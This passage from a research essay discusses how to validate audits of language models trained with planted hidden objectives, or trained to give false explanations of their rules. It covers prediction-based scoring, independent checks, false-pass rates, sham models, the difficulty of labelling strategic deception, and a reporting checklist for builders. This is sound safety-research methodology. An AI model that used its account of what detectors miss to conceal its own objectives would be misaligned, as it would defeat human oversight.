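### Scoring auditors by what they can predict

*Pando* uses models that fall between these small models and the hidden-objective models. It fine-tuned 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to give yes-or-no answers according to planted rules, each using one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. It kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples, and it doesn't claim that a model stores the rule in the form it was written.

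The main score uses the model's own decisions as the reference standard, so it does not depend on the written rule. The auditor sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and has to predict its decisions on other inputs. If the model has learned a slightly different rule from the planted one, an auditor who works out the learned rule gets credit for it.

The researchers also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently describe a false rule. Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were truthful. When they were absent or false, gradient-based tools improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

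Audits of hidden-objective models could use the same kind of score. The judge would ask auditors to predict the model's behavior instead of comparing their descriptions with the key. For example, an auditor could predict whether the replication model will use bullet points after reading that reward models like them, and whether it will do so after reading that a mathematician likes them. An auditor who thinks the model has only picked up odd habits from texts about AI would predict no change in either case, and the judge could check that prediction against the model's replies. An error in the builder's key would then no longer lower the auditor's score.

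The builder would still have to choose questions on which the rival keys disagree, and predictions can't separate a motive from consistent role-play.

Smith and colleagues suggest a related way to test lie detectors without labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes pays, and one of them gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. The detector might only have learned which role tends to lie in that game, so they recommend testing it on other games too.

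### Keeping the check away from the tools

If a builder still wants a key that records what the model pursues, she can check it with different people and tools from the ones she scores. The simplest way is to check with one family of tools and score another. For example, she might verify models with a sparse autoencoder and then score only activation oracles. The tool being scored then can't determine the key it is scored against. The two tools may still share blind spots, which she can look for by swapping their roles. If each tool scores much higher on the models the other passed than on the models the other rejected, the two are not independent.

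She should also fix the details of the check before she sees any results, including the layer, the threshold and the test prompts. Suppose a check has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at any one layer. If she tries 20 layers and accepts a pass at any of them, the chance of a false pass rises to as much as

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

if the layers give independent results. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

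A separate team can run the check, so that nobody who builds an audit tool knows which models passed or why. Auditing games already split people into a red team that makes the models and a blue team that investigates them, which prevents the blue team from tuning its tools to the answers. But the red team still has to prove what its models believe or pursue.

Researchers can use sham models to count false alarms, such as when an auditor reports that a model "seeks high scores from reward models" but it was trained to please magazine editors. Every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, so AuditBench scores don't show how often an auditor would report a behaviour that isn't there.

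Finally, a builder can report each tool's score on all her models as well as on the verified ones. Let $S$ be the score on all of them if she counts every model as having the objective, and $q$ the share that really have it. Let $d$ be the tool's detection rate on those models and $f$ the rate at which it reports the objective in the others. Then

$$S = qd+(1-q)f$$

A useful tool reports the objective at least as often when it is present as when it is absent, so $f$ lies between 0 and $d$. It follows that

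$$S \le d \le \frac{S}{q}$$

In the earlier example of a filtered benchmark, the tool related to the check scored 48% on all 100 models. If the builder knew that 80% of the models had the objective, even without knowing which ones, she could conclude that the tool's true detection rate was between 48% and 60%. (It was 58%.) If sham models gave her an estimate of $f$, she could calculate $d$.

The weak point is $q$. If she could show only that half of the models had the objective, the range would be 48% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use. So she still needs a way to judge whether a model has the objective.

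### The sceptical case

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell whether an example is deceptive or honest. A good test of a deception detector needs examples that are clearly one or the other, and they identify several obstacles to finding them.

One obstacle is that a trained response can look strategic. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play outside may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One suggested test is to watch what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit.

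Another obstacle is that a model that lies may be role-playing, like an author writing a lying character, and not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers often get models to lie by placing them in a fictional situation, such as guarding a secret facility during an inspection by the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that prompt with stage directions about its upright posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

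A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise, though it readily dropped more far-fetched characters. A researcher who labelled its claim to be Qwen a lie would probably have been wrong.

They then consider five ways around these obstacles. They think most of them are worth pursuing, but that none is enough by itself.

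| Workaround | Attraction | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from written reasoning | A stated intent to deceive is rarely ambiguous | Unspoken deception counts as honest |
| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Researchers choose the belief | They still have to check that the model adopted it |
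| Study models acting in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict what a model says | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | This has often worked in machine learning | Without clear cases of strategic deception, nobody can test it |

The argument applies to planted objectives too, since "pursues high scores" is also a claim about what a model believes and wants. But the builder of a hidden-objective model knows which beliefs she tried to plant and can test them separately, for instance with a truth probe. She can then often infer what the model wants from what it believes and does. She can also run a version of the sceptical-owner test by telling the model that its graders have changed their minds. Role-play remains a problem, because the training documents describe a character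 for the model to play.

Smith and colleagues expect that researchers could in principle identify strategic deception in AI systems, as biologists can in some animals. They also use a practical definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. A builder who defined pursuit of an objective in the same way could check her key with behaviour alone, without using an interpretability tool as the reference standard. However, the key would not describe what happens inside the model.

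### Can imperfect checks support one another?

Several different checks used together might be good enough even if no single one is. Psychologists faced this problem with traits such as anxiety, which they can't observe directly. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several unlike methods. Different methods should give similar readings of the same trait, which they called convergent validation. Those readings should also agree more closely than one method's readings of two different traits. If a method gives similar readings for every trait, the readings mostly reflect the method rather than the traits.

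Suppose a builder has twenty models, some trained to please reward models and some to please magazine editors, to varying degrees. She measures both aims in every model, once with a sparse autoencoder and once with a behavioural test in which reward models and editors want different things. The two methods' readings for pleasing reward models have a correlation of 0.6. But the autoencoder's readings for the two aims have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, so it is probably responding to something that both kinds of training produce. Its agreement with the behavioural test is therefore weaker evidence than the 0.6 alone would suggest.

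Agreement between two methods also can't show which of two keys is correct if neither method can distinguish them, as with the replication model's held-out biases and SAE feature 30277.

The history of thermometers gives more reason for optimism. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists developed accurate thermometers without an accurate one to compare them with. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to measure the temperature with another thermometer, whose accuracy was just as uncertain. They started by using the human sense of hot and cold to pick out instruments that roughly agreed with it. They then used those instruments to correct the senses where they were misleading, and better instruments to correct the first ones. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another.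 Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

Builders could likewise start with crude behavioural keys, find the tools that do well on the clearest cases, and use those tools to re-examine doubtful keys. They could use Regnault's test from the start, because it needs no answer key. If a tool's results change with the layer examined, or with the random seed used to train the tool, it isn't yet reliable enough to correct anything else. The logit lens failed this test on the submarine models.

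The sociologist Harry Collins described how such a process can become circular. In the early 1970s, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other physicists built their own detectors and found none. To know whether a detector was any good, they had to know whether there were waves strong enough for it to detect, and to know that, they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He argued that experiments alone did not end the dispute, and that physicists also relied on judgements about one another's competence and about what was plausible. The philosopher and historian Allan Franklin disagrees, arguing that physicists had good scientific reasons to reject Weber's claim, including errors in his analysis.

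One way to break the regress is to calibrate a detector with an artificial signal. Weber's critics did this with electrical pulses, but Collins pointed out that the method assumes the pulses are similar enough to gravitational waves. Planted objectives are the artificial signal in auditing, so a tool that finds them may still miss an objective that arose by accident.

Anyone can check a key about behaviour by asking for a hundred recipes and counting how many include chocolate, so the regress threatens only a key about what the model pursues. If a sparse autoencoder finds no objective in the replication model, one researcher can blame the tool and another the key. Weber couldn't switch gravitational waves off, but builders can train matched models with and without the objective, change what those models believe about their graders, and see which tools give different results. This makes gradual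 correction more promising here than it was for Weber, although a builder who trains a model towards an objective still can't be sure that the model has it.

Keeping only the models on which all the checks agree may also make a benchmark unusually easy. *Did you lie?* raises the possibility that a model whose beliefs several methods can detect is also easier for other methods to detect. It is safer to keep all the models in the results and record the agreement as a measure of confidence in each key.

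### A reporting checklist for builders

- State whether the key is about the training data, the model's behaviour or what it pursues, and name a finding that would show it to be wrong.
- List the evidence for each part of the key and the tool that produced it. Mark anything added to the key because of an internal finding.
- Say which layers, thresholds and prompts you fixed before seeing results, and how many alternatives you tried.
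- Say who ran the check, and whether they also built or tuned any of the tools being scored.
- Report how many models you trained, how many you left out and why.
- Give the results of the same check on the starting model, a model trained only on the documents, and a sham model.
- Name the models used to tune each tool, and give scores without them.
- List any training data, activations or language models that the check shares with the tools.
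- Give each tool's score on all models and on the verified ones, with its false-alarm rate on sham models.
- Publish the checks that found nothing, with an estimate of how often they would have succeeded if the objective were there.
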